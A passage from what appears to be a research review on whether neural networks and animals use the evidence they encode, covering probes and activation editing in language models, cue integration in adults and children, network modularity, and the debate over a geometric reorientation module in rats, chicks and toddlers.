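The stereotype questions suggest a simpler cause. "Undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of them, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, compared with 38% to 51% for the probes. Llama may give that option higher scores when it is correct but still choose it too rarely because it favours definite answers too strongly overall. This would be the multiple-choice equivalent of the badly placed threshold. The probes were also trained on labelled questions, so they could learn how often "undetermined" is correct in this benchmark. Comparing the probes with Llama's own option scores, corrected for its general preference for each option, would help to separate these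 explanations.

### What repairs the answer

If a model encodes useful evidence, editing its activations might make its answer follow that evidence. Basu and colleagues tried four editing methods and counted how many missed hazards each one corrected and how many previously detected hazards it caused the model to miss.

- In Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts, switching off the concepts most associated with hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29.
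- In Qwen 2.5 7B, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Turning up the 20 features most associated with hazards changed no detections at all.
- At layer 22 of the same model, they moved the activations along the average difference between detected and missed hazards. At the strength they highlight, this corrected 6 of 79 misses and lost 6 of 65 detections.
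- A similar push at layer 23 corrected 5 misses and lost 5 detections at low strength. At ten times that strength, it corrected 19 and lost 4.

The strongest push raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 (55.6%) of 144. But these counts include only hazardous cases, so they don't show whether the model got better at recognizing hazards or just became more likely to flag any case. A push that only lowered the model's threshold for flagging a hazard would also correct many misses and lose few detections.

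The autoencoder's failure is also only weak evidence that the model can't use the hazard information. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active for each token, which is a lot for a method meant to isolate a few at a time. Editing random features also had no effect, so the edit may have been too weak to change any answer. A feature known to affect the model's replies would have been a useful positive control.

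Park and colleagues take a more targeted approach with their method, KAPPA. They train one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. KAPPA then changes the activations so that the second probe's scores match the first probe's, and changes everything else as little as possible. If the columns of K and P hold the two probes' weights, and we leave out constants, the smallest change to the activations h that does this is

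h′ = h + P(PᵀP)⁻¹(Kᵀh − Pᵀh)

Suppose each probe gives a single score, for one answer option. The probe for the correct answer uses the direction (0, 1), and the probe for the model's choice uses (1, 0). With activations of (−2, 3), the first probe gives 3, which favours the option, and the second gives −2, which opposes it. KAPPA changes the activations to (3, 3), so both probes now give 3.

Park and colleagues report that KAPPA improved accuracy more than earlier methods that edit activations, and that part of the benefit carried over to related tasks and free-form answers. But the first probe needs labelled questions. So KAPPA, like retraining a readout, can show that the activations contain enough information for more accurate answers, but not that the original model had already computed which option was correct.

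The repairs with the clearest results changed the threshold or trained the model again.

| Repair | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted threshold (Villuri and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | Correct judgements of validity | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Villuri and colleagues) | Qwen3-0.6B | Correct judgements of validity | 50.0% | 90.2% |
| Strongest push on activations (Basu and colleagues) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Hazards detected | 45.1% | 55.6% |
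| Training on edited pictures (Zhou and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Correct answers on VLMBias pictures | 11.6% | 65.2% |
| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | π0 | Instructed task completed when cues conflict | 0% | 48% |

The rows cover different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that a model may be able to use its evidence even when an edit fails. Moving one threshold was enough where the scores already ranked the cases well, and training could increase the weight of evidence that another cue had outweighed. Part of Zhou and colleagues' gain may come from memorisation, though, because they took both the training and test pictures from VLMBias.

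Step-by-step reasoning improved results more than a new threshold did, probably by adding computation. A model that reasons before it answers can work out information that its activations did not contain when the question ended, so a better answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the earlier answer left encoded information unused.

Training can also add an encoding that was missing. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tested whether models could count the rectangles and trapeziums that a short program would draw. Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral models counted well from the finished picture but poorly from the code alone. On the code, they did about as badly as matching models that had never been trained on pictures. Probes also found no more visual structure in their activations for the code than in those of the matching models, so the failure is closer to a missing encoding than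 to an unused one.

Singh and colleagues then gave a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the student, only the code and trained its last-position activations in every layer to match those of the original model given the picture. The student received no counts and no instruction to count. It still became clearly better at counting from code, even with up to eight shapes after training on at most four. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples. The original model produced useful visual activations from pictures but had never learned to produce them from text.

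### Larger models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026. Most of their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang tested models as large as Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and Singh and colleagues included a 72-billion-parameter model in their tests of counting from code. Probes and swaps require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can usually apply them only to models whose weights are public.

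The evidence on model size is mixed. In Villuri and colleagues' test, the threshold problem was gone at 4 billion parameters, and the probe had almost no advantage over the margin. Zhang found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B was insensitive to blurred regions about as often as the 7B version. But an insensitive answer can be correct, so that result doesn't show that larger vision-language models still fail to use evidence they need. Repeating the test with pairs like the two ostriches, where the correct answer changes with the picture, would be more informative.

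## Integration: separate and joint use of cues

A model that answers "two" when asked how many legs a pictured three-legged ostrich has gives the picture some weight, but too little. The right weight is hard to specify exactly in this case. When cues provide estimates of a quantity, such as a height or a position, the right weights can be calculated statistically, and psychologists have compared people's judgments with this standard.

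A system integrates two cues when it combines them into a single estimate, giving each a weight. It can instead switch between them, following one cue on some occasions and the other on the rest. One cue can also veto the other, so that only the first affects the response when both are present.

### Weighting cues by reliability

Suppose that two cues give estimates of an object's position. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the first estimate gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined estimate is also right on average, and its variance is

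w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

The variance is lowest where its slope, 2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂², equals zero. At that point w/(1 − w) = σ₂²/σ₁², so each cue's weight is proportional to the inverse of its variance:

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

lowest variance = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

If two cues give estimates of 10 and 15 with standard deviations of 1 and 2, their inverse variances are 1 and 0.25. Their weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than the better cue's variance of 1.

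Switching between cues can produce the same average as integrating them. Someone who follows the first cue on 80% of trials and the second on the rest also averages 11, but their individual answers cluster around 10 and 15.

| What the person does | Average answer, cues at 10 and 15 | Variance, cues at 10 and 15 | Variance when the cues agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrates with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 11 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
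| Follows the first cue on 80% of trials | 11 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| Lets the first cue veto the second | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Lets the second cue veto the first | 15 | 4 | 4 |

Only integration makes the answers less variable than they would be with the better cue alone, so experimenters look for that reduction.

The best weights depend on the assumption that the errors are independent. If the errors in this example had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be 1 and 0. The second cue would still be informative when it appeared alone, but a person who had both cues would be right to ignore it.

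### Adults combine sight and touch, but young children do not

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked four adults to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by adding noise to the display. This raised the smallest height difference that the participants could reliably detect by sight from about 4% to 20% of the ridge's height. For touch, it was about 8.5%. From those thresholds, the formula predicts a visual weight of about 0.82 with the clean display and 0.15 with the noisiest.

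To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, which none of the four people noticed. The weights were close to the predictions, and people judged height more precisely with both senses than with either alone. The noise level changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second each ridge was present. Ernst and Banks caution that people might discount one sense entirely if the conflict were larger.

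In *Young Children Do Not Integrate Visual and Haptic Form Information*, Gori, Del Viva and colleagues (2008) adapted this task for children aged 5 to 10, who compared the heights of blocks. Sight was about twice as precise as touch at every age, so the best weight for touch was only 0.2 to 0.3. The five-year-olds gave it 0.6 to 0.8. With both senses, their thresholds were as high as with touch alone and twice as high as with sight alone, so they would have judged the blocks better without touching them.

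The five-year-olds' thresholds fit a near-veto by touch better than they fit integration in the wrong proportions, which is how one might read the weights alone. A steady average with a weight of 0.7 on touch would have given thresholds about 1.4 times the visual ones, but the measured thresholds were twice the visual ones.

When the children judged the orientation of a bar, five-year-olds relied almost entirely on sight rather than touch, although the ideal weights for the two senses were roughly equal. In both tasks, performance was close to the statistical ideal by the age of 8 to 10.

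Gori and colleagues suggest that children keep the senses separate to calibrate one against the other while their limbs and eyes grow. A child who always blended the estimates from two senses could not use one to correct the other. The experiment does not test this explanation. The paper also cites evidence that infants of 8 to 10 months turn faster towards a combined light and sound than towards either alone, so young children can integrate some cues for some tasks.

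*Development of Cue Integration in Human Navigation* (Nardini, Jones and colleagues, 2008) found a similar delay for navigation. People had to return an object to its original place using visual landmarks, their sense of their own movement, or both. Having both cues made responses less variable in adults, but not in children aged 4 to 5 or 7 to 8. When the researchers put the cues in conflict, weighted averaging of the cues predicted the adults' behaviour, and switching between them predicted the children's.

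These children could use landmarks, since they used each cue when it was the only one available. The finding is therefore weaker than the claim about disoriented children, who seem to ignore a landmark altogether.

### Three meanings of "modular"

Calling the children's cues modular would be ambiguous, because researchers who study networks use the word in at least three senses. In the first, the architecture contains separate pathways. *Regularization Causes Modularity Causes Generalization* describes modules of this kind as groups of neurons that are more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the network. In the second, the cues occupy separable directions in the activations, so an experimenter can read or change one without affecting the other. In the third, the cues affect behaviour separately, meaning that changing one shifts the output by the same amount whatever the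 value of the other.

Three small networks, each with two cues, a and b, show that these properties are independent. The table's middle column describes the last layer before the output.

| Network | Separate pathways | Separable directions | Separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b travel through their own units, then add up in one hidden unit, h = a + b, and the output is 2h | Yes | No | Yes |
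| Two units each receive both cues and compute h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and the output is 3h₁ + h₂ = 4a + 2b | No | Yes | Yes |
| a and b travel through their own units, and the output is a × b | Yes | Yes | No |

Each network has two of the properties but lacks the third, so having two does not guarantee the third. In the second network, every unit mixes the cues, but h₁ + h₂ gives 2a and h₁ − h₂ gives 2b. Larger networks also show some of these properties without the others. Kirichenko and colleagues found roughly additive effects of bird and background in a network with no separate pathway for either.

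Ideal integration violates the third property when reliability varies. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, adding noise to the visual display made the same change in felt height have a larger effect on judgments of height. A system can therefore have completely separate senses even though the quality of one determines the influence of the other.

### Networks that encode more than the answer needs

To integrate two cues with a third, a system needs a measure of how reliable its estimate from the first two is. In statistical terms, it needs the posterior, the probability of each possible value given those cues. The centre of the posterior is the best estimate, and the width measures how uncertain that estimate is.

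Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained networks to combine two cues by minimising the squared error of a single estimate. This objective trains a network to output the centre of the posterior distribution, but not its width. They then froze the hidden layer and attached it to a larger network that also received a third cue. The larger network combined all three cues well, so they concluded that the hidden layer had largely preserved the width.

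In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) point out that a network that merely copied its inputs into the hidden layer would pass this test too, because the larger network could work out the posterior from the copies. They therefore also require the hidden layer to discard any information not needed to compute the posterior.

In this version of the task, each cue was the activity of 50 simulated neurons that responded most strongly to different values of the same hidden quantity. A gain that changed from trial to trial scaled each population's activity, and higher activity gave a more reliable estimate. The network had 200 hidden units and one output. Adding the activities of corresponding neurons in the two populations weights the cues correctly without a separate calculation of reliability, because the more reliable population contributes more to the sum. The sum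 also contains all the information needed to compute the posterior, so a network could discard the two original patterns without losing precision.

Kalburge and Lengyel trained one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to reconstruct the inputs. The posterior was easy to recover, but so were the inputs. The trained networks had compressed the inputs no more than the copying network had. When training covered only low gains and testing included higher ones, the networks first encoded the posterior well and then lost part of it. By the end, they behaved as if the uncertainty were constant.

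When training covered the full range of gains, the networks' estimates were close to the best possible, which requires using both cues with suitable weights. These results therefore do not show a failure to integrate the cues. However, the hidden layer lacked a compact code for the result. The objective did not penalise the extra information, and the single output could ignore it. As with the pendulum's energy, a new readout can use the posterior's width, but the original task did not require the network to use it.

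Whether such a network "represents probabilities" depends partly on the definition. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, define probabilistic representations by how later computations use the uncertainty. Kalburge and Lengyel instead set a requirement on what a given layer retains. They also describe a weaker standard, under which a layer may keep surplus information if a linear readout can isolate the posterior. Their cue-combination networks met the linear part of that standard, but so did the copying network, so this result provides little evidence about what training achieved.

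### Navigation agents

*Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* (Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, 2024) compared more and less modular agents on a task that macaques had also learned. A target appeared on the ground for 300 milliseconds, then the agent had to steer to the remembered spot and stop there. It could estimate its own speed from its last joystick command or from the apparent motion of the ground. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 times the maximum speed for the joystick command and 0.1 times for the ground motion. The ground motion should therefore get a weight of 0.8, as in the worked example.

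Like the CoinRun agent, each of these agents had an actor and a critic. In the less modular design, which the paper calls holistic, the actor or critic was a single recurrent network. In the modular design, a recurrent network estimated the agent's situation and passed the estimate to a second network without memory, which computed the movement (in the actor) or its value (in the critic).

After training the agents, the researchers made one source of information noisier at a time. The modular agent's performance fell most when the observed motion became noisier, as expected if it relied mainly on that source. Agents with a holistic critic behaved more as if they relied on the joystick command, the less reliable source. Their estimates improved with much longer training or a larger difference in reliability between the sources.

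The difference mattered when Zhang and colleagues made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as powerful, because predictions based on the old joystick were now wrong but the visible motion was still accurate. The modular agents stopped closer to the target than the holistic ones, and probes recovered their position from the activations more accurately. The modular agents also coped better with unexpected pushes. Zhang and colleagues found other tasks on which the holistic agent did better, so modularity helped here because it suited this task's structure.

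The modular agent separated the estimate of its situation from the choice of movement, but both cues entered the same recurrent network, which integrated them. Its results are therefore not evidence that each cue should have its own module.

In *Visual and Goal Vector Signals Interact to Shape Behavior and Spatial Representations* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2025), an agent had to find an unmarked goal in an arena with coloured walls. It processed two cues in separate pathways that joined before the output. One pathway received the agent's view. The other received a goal vector, which was supplied directly in place of what an animal could work out from its own movements.

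When training always supplied both vision and the vector, the agent relied more on vision. When the researchers added noise to the vector during training, the agent came to ignore the vector almost completely. Removing the vector after training then made almost no difference, and the agent navigated poorly with the vector alone. When the researchers randomly removed one signal or the other during training, the agent learned to navigate with either.

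Ignoring the noisy vector was not necessarily a mistake. If the view is free of noise and sufficient to find the goal, its variance is zero and the formula gives it all the weight. In the simulation, agents with a very noisy vector learned slightly faster in the light than agents with a less noisy one, though they could not learn in the dark. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng compare these agents with mice with cerebellar damage, which also learned slightly faster in the light but could not learn in the dark.

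Reliability does not explain the whole pattern, because the agent did not ignore vision in the same way when the view was noisy. This suggests that vision was also more available to this network. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng did not probe the vector pathway, so the agent may have encoded the noisy vector without using it, or may have stopped encoding it in a usable form. They did find that some units that responded to particular places in the arena needed both signals to keep responding to the same place, while others needed only one.

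### Why joint training can leave a modality unused

A modality is a kind of input, such as pictures, sound or text. Networks trained on several modalities often go through a unimodal phase, when they have learned to use one modality but not yet the others. Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how long this phase lasts. They found that it depends on the depth at which the modalities join, the statistics of the data, and the starting weights.

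A small case shows why. Let modality A be a number with a variance of 4, modality B a number with a variance of 1, and the target A + B. Each modality passes through two layers of its own before the network adds the results, as in the squared-parameter example of cue competition. While the weights are small, each pathway grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the covariance between its input and the remaining error. If the weights start equal and very small, the times at which the network learns the two modalities satisfy

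t_B / t_A = 1 + (c_A − c_B) / r_B

where c_A and c_B are the modalities' covariances with the target, and r_B is B's covariance with the error left after the network has learned A. If A and B are uncorrelated, c_A is 4 and both c_B and r_B are 1, so B takes four times as long as A. With a correlation of 0.5 between them it takes 5 times as long, and with a correlation of 0.9 about 17 times. If the correlation is perfect, r_B is zero and training never gets round to B. Starting weights of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 double both times and therefore double the delay.

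The network may learn the less useful modality first. If the target is A + 3B, the covariances of A and B with the target are 4 and 3, so the network still learns A first, even though A accounts for 4 units of the target's variance and B for 9. It does so because A's values are larger, which makes A more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

The delay mostly disappears if both modalities enter the same first layer, because learning A then strengthens hidden-to-output connections that B can also use. If the modalities join later, the weights in B's private layers are still close to their starting values after the network has learned A. More private layers lengthen the delay, because the error signal for each layer is multiplied by the weights of the others. If every weight starts at 0.1, that factor is 0.1 for a modality with two private layers and 0.01 for one with three.

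With enough data, the delay ends and the network learns both modalities. The delay can become permanent when the network has more adjustable weights than the training examples can determine. Suppose modality A consists of 100 numbers per example and there are only 50 examples. A linear network can usually fit all 50 targets exactly from A alone, including any part that depends on B. If it does this during a long unimodal phase, no training error remains to learn B from, and the network will do badly on new examples.

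A modality that the network never learns in this way is likely to be poorly encoded as well as unused, because its pathway stays close to its random starting weights. But a pathway that comes from a pretrained network, as the vision encoder of a vision-language model usually does, can encode the evidence in detail even when the layers that should combine it with the text have learned little about it.

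Zhang, Latham and Saxe extend their results to nonlinear networks only in certain settings, but experiments on practical networks show related effects. In *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026), three systems for detecting anomalies in colour and depth images each suppressed one type of image, even though training on that type alone worked well. Interfering with early learning did damage that later training could not reverse.

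Early training matters even when neither modality has a head start. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports critical periods for pairs of similar images, such as the left and right views of a scene. The paper argues that networks should train on all modalities from the start, because adding pictures or sound to a network pretrained on text produces representations that miss information available only from the combination. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025), however, reports that training sound and video separately first helped up to a point, after which the potential for combining them declined.

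## Encapsulation: the case from disoriented rats, chicks and children

Some psychologists claim that when animals and toddlers are disoriented, the process that restores their sense of direction can't take in a smell or the colour of a wall, even when they have noticed the cue and need it.

### What encapsulation means

The idea of encapsulation comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book on the modularity of mind. Duval (2019), in *Where Am I?*, explains that Fodor listed nine properties of a modular process, but later work, including Fodor's own, focused on two. A process is domain-specific if it handles only one kind of task or input. It is encapsulated if, once it is running, it can reach only a limited part of the information in the mind. Fodor's main example was the process that identifies the speech sounds someone has uttered. In his account, it relies on its own stored rules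 about sound frequencies and ignores nearly everything else the listener knows, such as the time of day or the speaker's wider intentions.

Encapsulation limits what information a process can use, so behaviour alone is weak evidence for it. A rat that ignores a white wall may not have noticed it, which is inattention. It may have noticed the wall but given it too little weight to change the outcome, which is low salience. Or it may have learned from experience that white walls don't show where food is, which is learned disregard. In all three cases, the process that chooses where to search could use the wall in other circumstances, whereas an encapsulated process could not.

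### Four corners

Researchers in this field call the shape formed by the walls "geometry", and colours, patterns, smells and separate objects "features". Suppose food lies in one corner of a rectangular box, and an animal facing this corner has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right. The diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement, because a rectangle looks the same after half a turn. The other two corners have the long wall on the right.

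A disoriented animal that remembers only the shape of the box can therefore narrow the search to two corners. If one of the short walls is white and the rest are black, an animal that also uses colour can choose the correct corner every time. An animal that uses neither cue should search all four corners equally. So when an animal divides its searches evenly between the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, and rarely visits the other two, it has used the shape and not the colour. A search at the diagonally opposite corner is called a rotational error.

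Cheng and Newcombe, in *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*, describe the first version of the task, from Ken Cheng's doctoral work. The arena measured 120 by 60 cm and had a white wall, textured corner panels and smells in some corners. A rat found seven pellets of cereal at a random spot and ate three before Cheng removed it from the room. He turned an identical arena at random, buried the remaining food under sawdust, and returned the rat 90 seconds after removing it. In results Cheng published in 1986, each of the three rats made a significant number of rotational errors. All three dug in the correct place somewhat more often than they made these errors, but the difference was not significant.

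Cheng had not spun these rats, so they may have kept some sense of direction. Margules and Gallistel repeated the experiment in 1988 with rats they had spun, and these rats dug in the two places about equally often. *Modularity and development* (Hermer and Spelke, 1996) also describes an experiment by Biegler and Morris in a square arena, where shape gave no help. The arena had three black curtains and one white one, and the white curtain was always in the same position relative to the food. The disoriented rats still failed to find the food.

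### Toddlers in a white room

Hermer and Spelke reported the same pattern in children in *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children* (1994), and their 1996 paper reports a longer series of experiments. The room measured about 4 by 6 feet. A parent hid a toy in one corner while a child aged 18 to 24 months watched. The parent then covered the child's eyes, turned the child round at least four times, and let the child search. Adults did a similar task with a bunch of keys. In some sessions one short wall was bright blue, and in others the room contained a toy truck and a toy bear.

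The table totals the first searches on the first three trials of each session, with 16 people in each row. Two of the children's rows are missing one search.

| Session | Correct corner | Diagonal opposite | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, all walls white | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, one blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Children, all walls white | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Children, one blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |
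| Children, blue wall after pointing or play | 23 | 19 | 5 |
| Children, truck and bear after pointing or play | 24 | 17 | 6 |

In the three sessions with a landmark, the children chose the correct corner 62 times and its opposite 61 times. Hermer and Spelke had tried to make the landmarks hard to miss. In the sessions in the last two rows, the experimenter either pointed out the landmarks or joined the child in playing with them for several minutes beforehand.

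In the fourth row, the children searched the wrong corner significantly more often than the correct one over the whole session. This was probably chance, because the result did not recur in the next experiment. If the difference were real, it would mean the children could tell the two corners apart.

Adults used the blue wall almost perfectly, and all 12 who were asked about it mentioned its colour. In the white room, only two of them mentioned the room's shape, one of whom did so after further questions, and many thought they had searched at random. According to Cheng and Newcombe, later work from the same laboratory found that children begin to use features in this task at about age six.

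### The argument for a closed process

The argument has three premises: the child can detect and remember the feature, uses it in other tasks, and ignores it when disoriented even though using it would help. The conclusion is that reorientation depends on a process that can't take features as input.

Hermer and Spelke tested the first two premises with a pair of boxes that had the same shape but different colours and patterns. The boxes stood in opposite corners of the white room, and one held a toy. Disoriented children chose the correct box in about 58% of their searches, which did not differ significantly from chance. Children who kept their sense of direction, but whose eyes were covered while the experimenter moved the boxes, chose correctly about 87% of the time.

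To test whether spinning had made the first group forget the colours, Hermer and Spelke disoriented a third group in the same way, then led them out of the room to the two boxes, which now stood side by side. These children didn't need to recover their bearings, because the box had plainly moved. Of the 16 children, 11 chose correctly on the first trial and 13 on the second. The experimenter who scored these searches knew where the toy was, which is a weakness, but the children did reliably better than those who had searched inside the room.

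*Development and the Geometric Module* concludes that these contrasts rule out explanations based on motivation or attention. Gouteux (2001) concludes more cautiously that reorientation depends "in part" on a system sensitive to only some of what the animal detects and remembers.

I think the caution is justified. The premises establish that reorientation makes little use of features under these conditions, but they don't establish that it cannot use them, since a process that could use features but gave them zero weight would produce the same behaviour. The two-box experiment could in principle have distinguished a small weight from a closed process, one that cannot use features at all, because the room's shape favoured neither box and even a slight influence of colour would have shifted the children's choices. The expected score is 50% if the process is closed and slightly higher if colour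 has a small weight. The children scored 58%, but with only 16 children, that result can't distinguish between the two.

### Stripes, rats and chicks

Lee, Austen and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*, returned to Cheng's question with a simpler feature, a wall of black and white stripes in an otherwise black arena. The rectangular arena had the same dimensions as Cheng's. An animal ate from a feeder in one corner, and the experimenters then turned it in a dark box for 30 seconds. The animal then had 60 seconds to search the arena, where every feeder was now empty. The goal changed from trial to trial so that the animals could not rely on learning one rewarded place. The experimenters measured the share of time each animal spent near each feeder.

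| Arena | Rats | Chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | Used shape (11 rats) | Used shape (10 chicks) |
| Square with one striped wall | Used stripes when the goal was beside them (9) | No detectable use of stripes (8) |
| Rectangle with one striped wall | Used shape, and probably stripes (9) | Used shape only (8) |

In the square arena, rats whose goal was at a striped corner spent 72% of their time at the two striped corners. Attraction to stripes alone can't easily explain this, since rats whose goal was at a black corner spent only 54% of their time there. But the rats did not distinguish the left end of the striped wall from the right. They apparently remembered that the food was near the stripes, without using the stripes to work out which way they were facing.

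In the rectangle with stripes, rats preferred the correct corner to its diagonal opposite (p = 0.05). The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.76, meaning that the average preference was about three-quarters of its standard deviation between rats. With nine rats, the result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to one about twice that size. The evidence that individual rats combined the cues is suggestive. The rat ranked fifth spent 36% of its time at the correct corner, 24% at the opposite one, 27% at the other corner with the matching wall pattern, and 13% at the last. These figures are close to the 38%, 22%, 25% and 15% expected if shape and stripes had each biased its search independently.

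The chicks seem to fit the original claim better. They followed the shape of the rectangle and showed no preference between the correct corner and its opposite. In a separate experiment, six chicks trained with rewards spent 91.9% of their time on the striped side during a free test, so chicks can see the stripes and learn to use them.

That result does not show that the untrained chicks paid attention to the stripes. Lee and colleagues mention that newly hatched chicks prefer smaller visual features, so the pattern may have suited the rats better. Also, even if chicks used the stripes as much as the rats did, a test with eight chicks would fail to detect this about half the time.

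Lee and colleagues conclude that their rats' behaviour is inconsistent with a geometric module that controls behaviour on its own, but not with one that works alongside a separate feature detector. A single process that weighs both geometry and features could also produce the same behaviour.

### Room size

According to Lee and Spelke's (2010) summary of the evidence, disoriented children use a coloured wall in a room of 2.4 by 3.7 m, when the target is directly at a corner and they can move around freely, but rely on shape alone in a room of 1.2 by 1.8 m. This counts against encapsulation, because an encapsulated process should ignore colour regardless of room size. *Children's Use of Landmarks* identifies room size as an uncontrolled difference behind the conflicting results of earlier studies.

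Trained chicks show a related effect. In *Dissecting the Geometric Module*, chicks learned to find food in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall. The researchers then moved the blue to an adjacent wall, so that wall color and wall length gave conflicting cues. In a large room, the chicks went to the corner that was correct relative to the blue wall, but in a small room they went to the corner where the wall lengths were correct. Since they had learned to use the blue wall in both rooms, room size seems to have changed how much weight they gave it rather than whether they could use it.

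One possible reason is that a distant wall indicates direction more reliably than a near one, so it deserves more weight. If a child steps half a metre sideways from the middle of the small room, the direction of the centre of an end wall changes by about 29 degrees, compared with about 15 degrees in the large room.

*The Geometric World of Fishes* (Baratti, Potrich and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect of room size in fish and gives another possible explanation. In a small room, an animal can see a long and a short wall at once, while in a large one it may see only part of the long wall. Larger rooms would then make the room's shape harder to use, rather than making features more useful.

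### Training and reward

In another of Cheng's experiments, the food stayed in one corner on every trial. Rats learned to prefer the correct corner to its opposite, although they still made systematic rotational errors. They probably used the features at the corners themselves. Baratti and colleagues report that the rats could no longer choose between the two corners after Cheng removed the panels there, even though other panels remained.

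The clearest case of change with experience comes from mice. In *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus* (2024), Gagliardi, Normandin and colleagues used two rectangular chambers of the same shape with different markings on their walls. The reward was in a corner with the long wall on the right in one chamber and on the left in the other. A mouse therefore had to recognise the chamber to know which diagonal pair of corners to search.

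Over three days, 14 disoriented mice made about 75% of their first digs on the correct diagonal, so they were using the markings to recognise the chamber. On the first day, however, they dug equally often at both ends of that diagonal, so they were not using the same markings to work out which way they were facing. By the second day, they preferred the rewarded end.

The first day's result is better evidence of a task-specific limit than the usual comparison between separate experiments, because a mouse both used and ignored the same feature during one search. The second day's result shows that the limit on behaviour was temporary.

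Defenders of the module reply that reward training engages another system. Lee (2006) proposes two processes, one that restores the sense of direction from geometry and one that associates landmarks with a goal. Animals in a training experiment can thus learn to approach a marked corner without using the mark to reorient themselves. On this view, only spontaneous searches reveal the module, because long training hides its limits.

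The rats in the striped arena are a problem for this reply. They used the stripes from the start, without repeated reward at one corner, so the second process can't consist only of slow learning from reward. If it can also detect at once that food is near a striped wall, as Lee and colleagues now suggest, the two-process account can explain these rats, but it rules out fewer possible results. It still predicts that this process will mark places without giving direction, and the results from the square arena fit that prediction.

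Brain studies have not settled the question either. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that learning places from boundaries depends more on the hippocampus, and learning them from landmarks more on the dorsal striatum. In *The hippocampus is not a geometric module* (2014), Sutton and Newcombe object that the main human experiment had distant landmarks beyond the boundary, which may have caused the hippocampal activity. In their own experiment with virtual rooms, the hippocampus was more active when one wall was red than when all four were white.

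### Does shape compete with features?

If animals learn geometry through a separate system, a feature near the goal should not reduce what they learn about shape. Blocking and overshadowing, which arise when cues share one error signal, should therefore be absent. Lee and colleagues list studies that found both, as well as studies in which a feature improved learning about shape, an effect called potentiation.

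Early failures to find competition between shape and features may not support the module, as they first seemed to. In the model that Miller and Shettleworth (2007) present in *Learning About Environmental Geometry*, shape and features compete as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, but the animal's choices determine how often each cue is paired with reward. An animal in a plain rectangle that visits the correct corner and its opposite equally often finds food on half of its visits to corners with the correct shape. If a feature draws the animal to the correct corner almost every time, it finds food on nearly all of these visits. This extra reward can cancel the effect of competition on learning about shape, or even exceed it.

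Shared learning can produce blocking, potentiation or no visible effect, so the absence of blocking is poor evidence for a separate system. Finding blocking does count against a separate system for learning about shape in trained animals. But the experiments that found it also used repeated reward, so a defender of the module can attribute the competition to the associative process.

### A picture or a set of weights

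View-matching theories explain rotational errors without any representation of the room's shape. The animal stores a view from the goal, compares it with what it sees now, and moves in short steps that reduce the mismatch. Suppose a view has 1,000 points and a patterned panel fills 20 of them. At the diagonally opposite corner, the outline of the walls matches and only those 20 points differ, while at a neighbouring corner hundreds might. An animal that always moves towards a better match can stop at either end of the correct diagonal, depending on where it starts. The panel enters every comparison but has too little influence to redirect the search, so in this report's terms it is underused, and no process is encapsulated.

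Lee and Spelke (2011), in *Young children reorient by computing layout geometry, not by matching images*, reply that children reorient using extremely subtle geometry. Duval (2019), in *The representation selection problem*, describes one such layout from their work, a rectangular frame of white rods 2 cm high on a light grey floor. The frame would only slightly change what a child sees. Lee and colleagues add that a rat matching images should have distinguished the two striped corners of the square arena.

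Duval argues that each side can explain the findings the other relies on, and that the evidence can't currently settle the dispute. He thinks view-matching theories can't explain how an animal that remembers views of many places selects the right one to compare with what it sees, whereas a theory that adds a selection mechanism to a geometric module can. The mice that used markings to recognise their chamber would fit such a theory, since features could help to select the stored map without helping to align it.

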